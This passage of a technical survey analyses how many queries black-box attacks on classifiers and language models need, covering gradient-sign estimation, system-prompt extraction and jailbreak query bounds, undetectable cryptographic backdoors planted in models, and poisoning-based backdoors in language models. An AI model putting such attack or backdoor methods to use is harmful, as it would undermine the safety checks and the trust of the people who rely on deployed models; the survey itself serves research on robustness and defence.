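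If one perturbation can fool many classifiers, log₂(1/p) replaces log₂ K, where p is the largest fraction of the possible classifiers that any single perturbation fools.

### Guessing the signs of a gradient

Many attacks that use scores try to estimate the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. It raises an input coordinate by r if the gradient is positive there and lowers it by r if the gradient is negative. A black-box attacker has to find these signs with queries.

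Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, consider an idealized version of this problem. The attacker submits a guess for all d signs and learns only how many are right. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to d, so q answers can distinguish at most (d + 1)^q cases. There are 2^d sign patterns, so an attacker who wants to be certain of every sign needs

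q ≥ d/log₂(d + 1).

The bound is about 265 queries for the small colour image and 8,750 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly credit it to Vaishampayan (2012). They also prove that d queries are enough, because the number of signs a guess gets right is a linear function of the unknown signs, so d independent guesses give enough equations to solve for them.

The bound treats all d + 1 answers as equally likely, but a guess usually gets close to half of the signs right. For d = 3,072, the answer to a guess chosen in advance carries about 6.8 bits, compared with the 11.6 that the bound allows. An attacker who chooses all the guesses in advance therefore needs at least 450 queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe d/log₂(d + 1) queries as guaranteed by the sign-based view, but a lower bound can't guarantee that any attack needs so few.

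It also doesn't apply to attackers who see real scores. If the attacker moves a short distance in the guessed directions, the loss changes in proportion to the total size of the gradient coordinates whose signs were guessed correctly minus the total size of those guessed wrong. The attacker can work out the number of correct signs from this change only if all the coordinates have the same size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested a known search method on 80 signs, estimating the number of correct signs from the change in a simulated loss. When all the coordinates had the same size, the method found every sign after about 21 queries. With two different sizes, it stopped after 51 queries with four signs still wrong.

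Unequal sizes can also make an answer much more informative. If the attacker knows that the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every sign pattern gives a different total, so one exact answer reveals all the signs. For 3,072 coordinates, the answer would have to be accurate to about 3,072 binary digits, which no real service provides. Still, the example shows that the minimum of 265 queries comes from the limited answers in the idealized problem, so it doesn't apply to attacks that use precise scores.

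### Most of the signs can be wrong or random

An attack can also succeed without recovering every sign. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They gave FGSM the right sign for a random 20% of coordinates and a random sign for the rest, so about 60% were right overall. A single step, changing each colour value by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, then fooled the network on more than 60% of the photographs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the right signs for the largest 30% of coordinates were enough to make networks for three image collections misclassify about 70% of images.

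The lower bound falls sharply if the attacker needs only 60% of the signs. In 3,072 dimensions, at most about one sign pattern in 10^27 matches a given guess in at least 60% of places. Since 3,073^8 is about 10^28, the counting argument no longer rules out an attacker with 8 queries. For the ImageNet network, whose input has 268,203 values, the minimum falls from about 14,900 queries to about 430.

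Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly designed the SignHunter attack to exploit this. It starts with a random guess of the signs and flips all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip if it doesn't lower the loss. The attack has tested every coordinate individually after at most 8,192 queries for the small colour image. By then it is at least as effective as FGSM, if the changes in loss closely match the gradient.

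An attacker could do this with d + 1 queries by flipping one sign at a time. SignHunter flips whole blocks because this can correct many signs early. For example, if all coordinates have the same size and the starting guess is right in the first half of them and wrong in the second, three queries are enough to recover all the signs. The attacker stops as soon as the label changes, and on the ImageNet network the successful attacks averaged 579 queries.

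### What if the gradient could point anywhere?

Ilyas and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the direction of the gradient, not just its signs. To measure the slope in a direction v, the attacker takes a small step δ along v and divides the change in the loss f by δ:

(f(x + δv) − f(x))/δ ≈ v · ∇f(x).

Each measurement gives one linear equation in the d unknown coordinates of the gradient. On the ImageNet network, an attacker who measures every coordinate separately needs 268,204 queries, including one at the starting input. With only k < d measurements, many gradients fit the answers, and the least-squares method returns the shortest one.

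The leading attack at the time used natural evolution strategies (NES). It measures the slope in many random directions, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this is nearly equivalent to least squares when k is much smaller than d. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so correcting for the overlap between them makes little difference. (Their short statement of the theorem allows a gap of order √(k/d), which is larger than the inner product of about k/d that least squares itself achieves for a gradient of length 1. They say that the precise version gives a meaningful bound.)

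They also show that least squares is optimal in two cases. When the measurements determine the gradient and the errors are Gaussian, its estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. When there are far fewer measurements than coordinates, its estimate has the lowest variance of any that fits all the answers. They conclude that existing attacks leave little room for improvement if the attacker starts with no knowledge of the gradient.

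These theorems compare methods that use the same answers, so they aren't query lower bounds. But a short symmetry argument gives a lower bound for this problem. Suppose the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. After k exact measurements, the attacker knows only the part of the gradient in the space spanned by the k chosen directions. The rest is still equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to that space.

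We can measure the accuracy of an estimate by its cosine similarity to the gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. After k measurements in d dimensions, the average squared similarity is at most k/d, even if the attacker chooses directions adaptively. In 268,203 dimensions, a similarity of 0.1 therefore takes about 2,682 measurements. This limit holds even though each answer is an exact real number, which can carry unlimited information, so counting bits would give no bound. The limit doesn't apply to a gradient whose coordinates have the known sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on, because such a gradient can't point in every direction.

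Ilyas and colleagues exploit two regularities in the gradients of image classifiers. First, the gradient changes slowly during an attack. In their experiments, gradients at consecutive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the estimate from one step is a good starting point for the next. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole block of pixels.

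Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that using blocks reduced the number of dimensions on ImageNet by a factor of about 36. If the gradient were exactly constant within each block, reaching a similarity of 0.1 would take about 75 measurements instead of 2,682. Real gradients vary within blocks, so the actual reduction is smaller.

The improved attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and uses two queries at each step to test small changes to it in opposite directions. Ilyas and colleagues compared it with NES on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph. When they limited the largest change to any colour value, the failure rate fell from 22.2% with NES to 4.6% with the improved attack. On photographs where NES had succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 703. When they limited Euclidean distance instead, this average fell from 2,938 to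 999.

### Carrying the idea over to language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They define a target property, such as whether an attack has succeeded, and measure how many bits each reply gives about it. If this number is at most b, they claim that an attacker with failure probability κ needs at least

q ≥ log₂(1/κ)/b.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 4, on three kinds of attack, with up to 2,000 queries per attack. The first extracts the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model. The second, a jailbreak, gets the model to produce harmful text despite its safety training. The third recovers text that the researchers had tried to make the model forget.

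A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before choosing each token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible token. Kaneko and Baldwin compared attacks in which the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all three. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

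Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the measured bits per query. A slope of −1 means halving the bits per query doubles the number of queries. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of requests, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. They say none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1 at the 5% level, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1.

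The paper's estimate of the information may also be too low. Networks were trained to estimate it with three methods, each of which gives a lower bound on the true value, and the paper uses the largest result. It calls this choice conservative, but the information, b, is in the denominator, so underestimating it makes the minimum number of queries too high. To be safe, a defender would need an upper bound on the information.

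For jailbreaks, it is also unclear how extra disclosure could increase this measure. An automatic moderation classifier decides from the model's reply whether the attack succeeded. If it judges only the answer the attacker sees, that answer already contains all the information about success, so logits and reasoning can't add any. The measured differences must then come from different success rates or from what the estimating networks failed to detect. Logits and reasoning may still help the attacker choose a better next query, but this measure covers only information about whether the current query succeeded.

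### Checking the theorem

The claimed minimum is wrong even in a simple case. Suppose the target is the result of a fair coin toss and each answer reports it without error. One answer carries exactly one bit, so the attacker is certain of the result after one query. For κ = 0.01, however, the formula gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, which would mean the attacker needs at least seven queries. For κ = 0.5 it gives one query, although the attacker could guess the toss correctly half the time without making any.

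Adding noise to the answers doesn't fix the formula. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 13 queries. But the attacker can repeat a query five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only 0.86% of the time.

The proof by Kaneko and Baldwin starts correctly. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about the target before the attack, and let h be the largest uncertainty that can remain if the attacker names the target with failure probability at most κ. Fano's inequality says that the answers must supply the difference, so

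q · b ≥ H(T) − h.

The proof then goes from h being less than log₂(1/κ), which is true for small κ, to q · b being at least log₂(1/κ). This doesn't follow, because an upper limit on h only shows that q · b is more than H(T) − log₂(1/κ). For the coin toss with κ = 0.01, this difference is 1 − 6.6 = −5.6, which gives no lower bound on q.

The correct calculation uses the actual value of h, which is 0.08 bits for a binary target and κ = 0.01. The attacker then needs at least 0.92/b queries, which means one query for the noiseless coin toss and two for the version with 10% noise. Making κ smaller never raises the bound above 1/b, because a binary target contains only one bit.

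For a target with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the standard Fano bound of ((1 − κ) log₂ K − 1)/b queries. Their simpler formula follows from this bound when K is large enough (above about 210 for κ = 0.01), but it can be much weaker. For a 100-bit secret, the Fano bound is 98/b queries, while the simpler formula gives only 6.6/b.

Their argument for continuous targets fails too. They fix the allowed error in the attacker's estimate and let κ shrink towards zero. The bound from Fano's inequality then approaches a constant, but they replace it with log₂(1/κ)/b, which grows without limit. The replacement would be roughly right if the allowed error shrank in proportion to κ.

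For weak signals, the formula describes how the number of queries grows. Suppose each answer about the coin toss is right 51% of the time. An attacker who keeps asking until the evidence is strong enough needs a fixed amount of evidence, which grows with log(1/κ). Halving the information per answer therefore roughly doubles the number of queries, as in the experiments. But the formula's value is too high to be a minimum. For κ = 0.01 it gives about 23,000 queries, while the attacker needs only about 5,600 on average. Slopes close to −1 therefore support the inverse relationship between queries and information, but not the claimed minimum.

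The faulty step is in the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and Kaneko and Baldwin still state the bound in their abstract on the conference website. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from their university, MBZUAI, repeats the bound. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

### Learning a secret and finding an input

Even a correct version of the theorem would not limit jailbreaks, because it concerns a different task. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes attackers who want to infer hidden information from those who want to force a particular output. Extracting a system prompt is mainly a problem of inference, because the attacker must reproduce a text they don't know. An attacker who wants a jailbreak has to find an input that makes the model produce the output they want.

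After each jailbreak attempt, the attacker can usually see whether it succeeded, so they don't have to infer the success flag. Fano's inequality limits only how reliably they could infer it. But knowing the result of every attempt doesn't make success likely. In the testing game with 1,024 boxes, each answer reveals with certainty whether the chosen box contains the prize, yet winning half the time still takes 511 questions.

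To prove a valid bound for jailbreaks or adversarial examples, the prover must treat the model as the secret. The attacker starts with a set of possible models, and p is the largest share of them that any one input works against. The bound is ((1 − κ) log₂(1/p) − 1)/b, where b is the number of bits each answer gives about which model the attacker is querying. If one jailbreak works on half of the possible models, the bound is trivial, however little each answer reveals.

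Kaneko and Baldwin count a system-prompt extraction as successful if its text-similarity score is at least 0.80. One guess can therefore succeed against many slightly different prompts, so the relevant quantity is still log₂(1/p), which may be much smaller than the number of bits in the exact text.

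## Can cryptography hide adversarial examples from every query-limited attacker?

An attacker learns nothing from an answer they could have predicted. Cryptography makes it possible to build a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input but gives only answers that an attacker with limited computing time could have predicted. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for classifiers that one party trains for another. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company, which keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to find out whether such alterations exist.

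### Finding an example means forging a signature

The construction relies on digital signatures. Whoever holds the signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check it. A signature scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. An efficient attacker runs in time at most polynomial in the signature length n, and a negligible chance shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as n grows.

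The company starts with an ordinary classifier h. Its modified version, g, treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, g returns whatever answer the company wants; otherwise, it returns h's answer. The company can therefore change the answer for any input by altering at most n + 1 coordinates.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for every training procedure, and that no efficient attacker limited to queries can tell g from h. They assume that unforgeable signature schemes exist. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

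The proof turns any successful attack into a forgery. Suppose an attacker makes q queries to g and, with probability ε, finds an input on which g and h differ. A forger who knows h and the verification key can run the same attack without access to g. The forger checks the signature in each query and, if it is invalid, answers with h's output, which is what g would return. Once the attacker produces a valid signature, the forger has a forgery. The forger succeeds with probability at least ε and does little more work than the attacker, so ε must be negligible. Until the attacker produces a valid signature, h and g give identical answers, so the attacker also can't tell them apart.

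If h has no adversarial examples within the allowed distance, every adversarial example in g is planted, and an efficient attacker can't find one with polynomially many queries. Exact scores help no more than labels, because g returns the same scores as h. Suppose that t steps of work forge a signature with probability at most t/2^128. An attacker who takes a trillion steps, each of which could be a query, then has at most a 3 × 10^−27 chance of finding an adversarial example, even though the adversarial risk is 100%.

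The theorem covers only the planted adversarial examples. If h has others of its own, nearly all of them remain in g, and the attacker can find them as easily as before.

It doesn't help the attacker to see some of the company's altered inputs, either. Goldwasser and colleagues compare an attacker who can request altered versions of many inputs with one who sees none, and prove that the first has at most a negligibly better chance of finding a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels. (Their definition needs a small repair. It stops the attacker from reusing an altered input as the second member of the pair but not as the first, so the attacker could hand back an original and its altered version in reverse order. The proof works if the rule covers both.)

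### Hiding from unlimited computing time

The signature bound holds only against attackers with limited computing time. It covers an attacker who reads the verification key in g's weights, because the forger in the proof has the key too. But with unlimited computing time, that attacker could find a valid signature for a message without making any queries, by trying all 2^n possible signatures and checking each one with the key.

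An attacker with unlimited time but no verification key can predict every answer until a query contains a valid signature, as in the search for a secret cone. If no single input is valid under more than a share p of the possible keys, the attacker needs about (1 − κ)/p queries. However, unforgeability doesn't guarantee that p is small. A scheme could have a master signature that is valid under every key but would take far too long to compute in practice. An attacker with unlimited time could compute it without making any queries.

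Replacing the signature with a truly random secret makes the bound information-theoretic, meaning that it holds for unlimited computing time and without any unproved assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version in which g reduces each input to a checksum of n bits and changes its answer only if the checksum equals a random secret. Any given input matches the secret with probability 2^−n. Each query rules out one possible secret, as in the testing game, so an attacker who makes q queries succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/2^n. For n = 128 and a trillion queries, this is again about 3 × 10^−27.

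The random secret gives no protection once the attacker can read the weights, because they can then alter any input themselves. A single altered input also reveals the secret to anyone who knows how to compute the checksum.

| Attacker | Random secret | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only, limited computing time | Fails | Fails |
| Queries only, unlimited computing time | Fails | May succeed |
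| Reads the weights, limited computing time | Succeeds | Fails |
| Reads the weights, unlimited computing time | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A defense that works only against attackers with limited computing time has to rest on an unproved assumption. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that if attackers with unlimited computing time do noticeably better than efficient ones against a classifier, and an efficient program can sample the data, then some problems in NP are hard on average. Nobody has proved that such problems exist.

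### What a failed attack can't show

Suppose the bank has an efficient test that uses only queries and passes a perfectly robust classifier 99% of the time. By the signature theorem, the test also passes the modified version 99% of the time, up to a negligible difference, even though every input to it has an adversarial example. A low attack success rate in black-box testing therefore cannot establish robustness by itself. The tester also needs some reason to believe that the network contains no hidden mechanism.

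Reading the weights would reveal the signature check, but it can fail to reveal other kinds of tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random first-layer weights. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in such a network by changing only how the random numbers are generated. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

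But adversarial examples can be easy to find even when the tampering is undetectable. In the cosine network, the same secret change works for every input, so anyone who sees one original input and its altered version can work out the change. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides.

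Their own construction also makes the examples hard to find, but it uses a different kind of adversarial example, a pair of distinct inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output. The network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and its later layers roughly preserve distances. Even with unlimited computing time, a tester's advantage in telling tampered networks from untampered ones is only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For n/m = 10,000, this is about 0.01. An attacker with unlimited computing time could still find a pair by exhaustive search, so finding one is only computationally hard.

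Networks of this type contain such pairs even when nobody planted them, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them. This doesn't show that small changes that produce a wrong label are also hard to find in ordinary networks.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that labels in the training data can't install a cryptographic check in a network if the check is infeasible to learn. If training installs the check from labelled examples, the training procedure has learned it, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the check used an easily learned secret, and both stayed at chance when the secret was designed to be hard to learn.

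The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this obstacle because the company either writes the check directly into the network or tampers with the random numbers. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out hard-to-find errors that arise by accident, because no one has to teach the network where they are.

The bank can also try to remove adversarial examples without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that randomized smoothing, applied to a classifier's numerical outputs, removes adversarial examples up to a distance that depends on the noise, no matter who built the classifier. The smoothed classifier stays accurate if the true answers vary smoothly enough. But adding more noise makes it less accurate, and a company that knows the noise level can plan larger alterations.

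### An ensemble with secret labels

A defender can use secret randomness to protect an ordinary classification service. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, propose randomly splitting the N classes into two groups, M times, and training a binary classifier on each split. Each class has an M-bit codeword that records its group in each split. The service returns the class whose codeword best matches the M classifiers' answers. If at least a fraction r of the answers disagree with that codeword, the service abstains, which counts as a failed attack.

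The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm but not the splits. They submit one batch of label queries, chosen in advance, and must then perturb a given input so that the service returns a wrong class. Shi and colleagues assume that any fixed perturbation fails on at least a share δ of the random splits that separate the correct class from the target class. Formally, δ may shrink as N grows, but more slowly than any power of 1/N. This assumption resembles Głuch and Urbanke's transfer condition. The ensemble is closer to the random secret than to the signature check because, despite the paper's title, the assumption doesn't involve limited computing time.

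If δ is more than 2r, the paper bounds the attacker's chance of success by

e^(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

The proof omits a factor of N − 1 for the number of wrong classes. With δ = 0.4, r = 0.1 and 1,000 classifiers, the formula gives 2 × 10^−9, or 2 × 10^−8 for ten classes with the missing factor included. With 100 classifiers, it gives 14% even without that factor.

More seriously, the proof doesn't cover attackers who query near the threshold at which the service abstains. It requires the queries to reveal almost nothing about any one split, so a single classifier must almost never decide the service's answer. For ten classes, r = 0.1 and M = 1,000, Shi and colleagues' formula puts the probability that one does at about 10^−160 per query. But the calculation treats the classifiers' answers as coin tosses unrelated to the codewords. An attacker can build a similar ensemble from the public data and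 use it to look for an input on which about 10% of the answers disagree with one class's codeword. If the disagreements are independent, one classifier decides whether the service abstains on such an input about 4% of the time.

Shi and colleagues used two transfer attacks and 40 two-way classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 to test their assumption. It held for most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable when the attacker's target class was "frog". The ensemble also resisted a substitute-network attack with ten rounds of queries. However, the theorem covers only one round, and neither it nor the experiments cover attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries.

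The protection disappears if the secret leaks. With ten classes and 1,000 splits, the secret is only 10,000 bits long. If training is deterministic, an attacker who has these bits can repeat the training and find adversarial examples without any queries.

### Limiting time instead of queries

Garg and colleagues use signatures to defend a classifier. They start with a task whose classifier has a low risk but a high adversarial risk, and attach a signature and its verification key to every input. The classifier rejects any input with an invalid signature. An efficient attacker with query access can't noticeably raise the error rate above the original risk, because a perturbed input needs a new signature. The attacker can't substitute their own key either, because an error-correcting code ensures that this requires more changes than they are allowed. An attacker with unlimited time can forge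 the signature and reach roughly the original adversarial risk.

In a second construction, the classifier must always answer. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, while unlimited ones succeed about half the time. Both constructions change the task, so they don't protect a service whose inputs are ordinary, unsigned photographs.

Cryptography can also work against the defender. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that has a very robust classifier, but if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn the task. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) considers tasks in which one efficient perturbation method defeats every efficient classifier. An attacker who knows that method doesn't need to query the target.

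The same is true of the transferable attacks that Głuch and colleagues introduced alongside watermarks and defences. In their framework, the defender publishes a model that the attacker can read in full, so the attacker is limited by computing time, not queries. The defender can answer the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them as suspicious. They suggest that a defender needs computing time of about T² against an attacker with time T, if a defence exists at all. For tasks with bounded VC dimension, they prove that a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited time.

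Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) show in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that one of two outcomes holds for any classification task learnable with somewhat less than √S computation. Either an attacker with about S computation can fool every defender with much less than √S, or a defender with about S can withstand every attacker with much less than √S. For S = 10^18, the weaker side has far less than 10^9. When one side has this quadratic advantage in computing power, watermarks aren't needed as a third possibility.

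The guarantees for the attack and the defence are both modest, though. In one version, the attack needs to cause errors on only 10% of its inputs. The defence may get up to 25% of the attacker's inputs wrong, or more if it flags them at a rate that differs from its usual rate by at least 0.00005.

For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a case with neither a transferable attack nor a fixed-model defence. The result holds when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic, and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions. A defender can still withstand the attack by doing extra computation after the attacker has chosen the inputs. An attacker who has read the whole published model therefore hasn't seen everything that will produce the answers.

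## When are few queries provably enough?

If an attack provably succeeds within some number of queries, no lower bound for the same classifiers can exceed that number. For example, if 3,073 queries are always enough against some family of networks, nobody can prove that attacking it takes a million. Theorems that guarantee such an attack need a condition that rules out the hidden regions used to prove the exponential bounds, and they cover only the networks that meet this condition.

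### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights. A network in this state hasn't learned any task, so in theorems about such networks, an adversarial example is an input close to x whose score has the opposite sign from x's score.

The simplest case is a linear function f(x) = w · x, where w points in a random direction. In high dimensions, w is almost perpendicular to x, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving x directly against w changes the score by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the sign flips after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. For the small colour image, this distance is 1.8% of the input's norm (its distance from the origin). If colour values run from −1 to 1 and most are close to −1 or 1, each value changes by about two of the 256 brightness levels.

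*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that deep networks can be almost as fragile. The theorem covers random ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

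The proof shows that the gradient can't vanish near x. A ReLU network is linear until some unit switches on or off, and its gradient is the product of the weight matrices without the columns of inactive units. If a layer is much narrower than the one before, any fixed share of the columns is enough to reach every direction in the narrower layer. Near x, only about log d of the clearly active units in each layer can switch off, so enough columns remain to keep the gradient's length above a positive constant. If the input has norm √d, the score starts at √(log d) or less and falls at a constant rate, so it reaches zero within a distance of order √(log d).

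Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough for random networks with one hidden layer. Inputs again have norm √d. With high probability, the score and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, and the gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. Suppose the attacker picks a step that would take the score from f to −f if the gradient stayed constant, and the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length along the way. The new score is then between −0.8f and −1.2f, so its sign has flipped.

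This near-linearity rules out hidden regions. In the corner network, the gradient is zero around x and becomes large at the edge of the cone, a change that random weights almost never produce. Adding such a cone to a random network wouldn't protect it, because its easy-to-find adversarial examples would remain.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The proof must hold at every point in a ball around x, so it checks a fine grid of points and adds up the chances of failure. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. But after a narrow layer, the image of the ball has at most as many dimensions as that layer has units, so a much smaller grid is enough for the layers that follow.

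The newest result covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the score with probability at least 0.95. For gradient flow, the proof ends as follows. Suppose the score at x is at most a, its gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length is then at least 2C/3 within that distance, so moving 2a/C along the flow lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which takes it below zero.

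The table lists the conditions. The perturbation is of order ‖x‖/√d in every row, up to logarithmic factors.

| Random network | Activation | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Smooth | Less than exponential in d | One gradient step |
| One hidden layer | ReLU | Between order d log² d and about e^(d^0.24) | One gradient step |
| Fixed number of layers | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow |
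| Fixed number of layers | ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
| Convolutional, fixed number of layers | Smooth | Number of channels can't grow much between layers | One gradient step |

(Channels are the values stored at each position, such as the three colour values of a pixel. Daniely and Mehalel also require the number of channels to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. For a 32 by 32 image that logarithm is about 7, so whether three channels are enough depends on a constant that they don't specify.)

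For one hidden layer, the width doesn't have to be related to the dimension. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that as both grow, the perturbation's size relative to the input's norm goes to zero, and it still flips the sign of the output with high probability.

These theorems apply to very large networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the width of the widest layer and C is an unspecified constant. If C were 1, a network with one hidden layer would need a width of about 10^781. In experiments, much smaller networks are also fragile. Bubeck and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of random networks and inputs at each size. With one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the sign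 of the output every time once the dimension and width were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but had to be larger.

The number of layers does matter. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if a random ReLU network has at least d³ layers of suitable width, then with probability at least 0.9 its score is nearly the same for all inputs of a given norm. The sign is then the same for all of them, so there are no adversarial examples to find. For the small colour image, that is 29 billion layers. They don't know how fragility changes between these two extremes.

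### Measuring the gradient with d + 1 queries

The attackers in these theorems compute the gradient from the weights, so the papers don't count queries. An attacker who receives scores can instead estimate the gradient by measuring the slope along each coordinate with a step of length δ. This takes d + 1 queries, or 3,073 for the small colour image, plus one to check that the gradient step worked. So when one gradient step is enough and the model returns precise scores, no query lower bound can exceed about d.

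The scores don't have to be extremely precise. If the service rounds them to four decimal places, each difference is off by at most 0.0001. With δ = 0.1, each coordinate of the estimated gradient is then off by at most 0.001. Over 3,072 coordinates, the total error is at most 0.055, while the gradient's length is of order 1. With δ = 0.001, the error could be as large as 5.5, and the estimate might be useless. The attacker can use the larger δ because these networks are nearly linear. For smooth activations, curvature adds an error of only about 0.001 when δ = 0.1.

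ReLU units have kinks, where the gradient jumps as a unit switches on or off. If δ is small enough that no unit switches, the measured gradient is exact except for rounding error, which may be large. With δ = 0.1, about one unit in 1,700 switches during each query. The contributions of these units have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 3% of the gradient's length. Bubeck and colleagues handle kinks similarly in their proof, by showing that few units switch when the input moves a short distance.

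If the attacker accepts a larger perturbation, they need far fewer queries. Measuring the slope in k random directions reveals a part of the gradient with about √(k/d) of its full length. Moving along this part, the attacker has to go √(d/k) times as far, which is a distance of about ‖x‖/√k. A perturbation of 10% of the input's norm therefore takes about 100 queries, whatever the dimension. By the symmetry argument for gradients that could point anywhere, no attacker can do much better when the score is linear. (This assumes that the network is still nearly linear at that distance. The theorems guarantee it only for perturbations that become a vanishing share of the norm as d grows.)

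An attacker can sometimes reuse one set of queries for many inputs. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constant terms, f(x) − f(−x) is exactly linear in x, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. The attacker can find its coefficients v with 2d queries, two for each coordinate, and can use large input values so that rounding hardly matters. Bubeck and colleagues say that their proof also works for a step along v instead of the gradient. For the small colour image, 6,144 queries then give a direction that works on most inputs, and the attacker only has to choose between v and −v.

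None of this gives a query count when the model returns only a label. Small steps from x usually leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can't use them to measure slopes. In a random direction, the label typically changes only after a distance comparable to the input's norm, and the theorems don't guarantee that the model is nearly linear that far from x.

### Copying the network first

An attacker can also use queries to copy the network and then attack the copy with full access to its weights. This requires scores and a suitable architecture, but not random weights.

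Consider a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units:

F(x) = s₁ max(0, w₁ · x − b₁) + … + s_k max(0, w_k · x − b_k),

where each sᵢ is 1 or −1. Each unit creates a fold along the hyperplane wᵢ · x = bᵢ, and the function is linear between folds. A random straight line crosses every one of these hyperplanes, and its slope jumps at each crossing.

The attacker finds the crossings by repeatedly halving the line, then measures the gradient once in each of the k + 1 stretches they divide it into. The change in the gradient at a crossing equals wᵢ, up to sign. The attacker doesn't need to know which side of the crossing the unit is active on, because the two possibilities differ only by a linear function, which the gradient in the first stretch determines. With 100 hidden units and a small colour image, measuring the gradients takes 101 × 3,073 = 310,373 queries, and finding the crossings takes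 some more.

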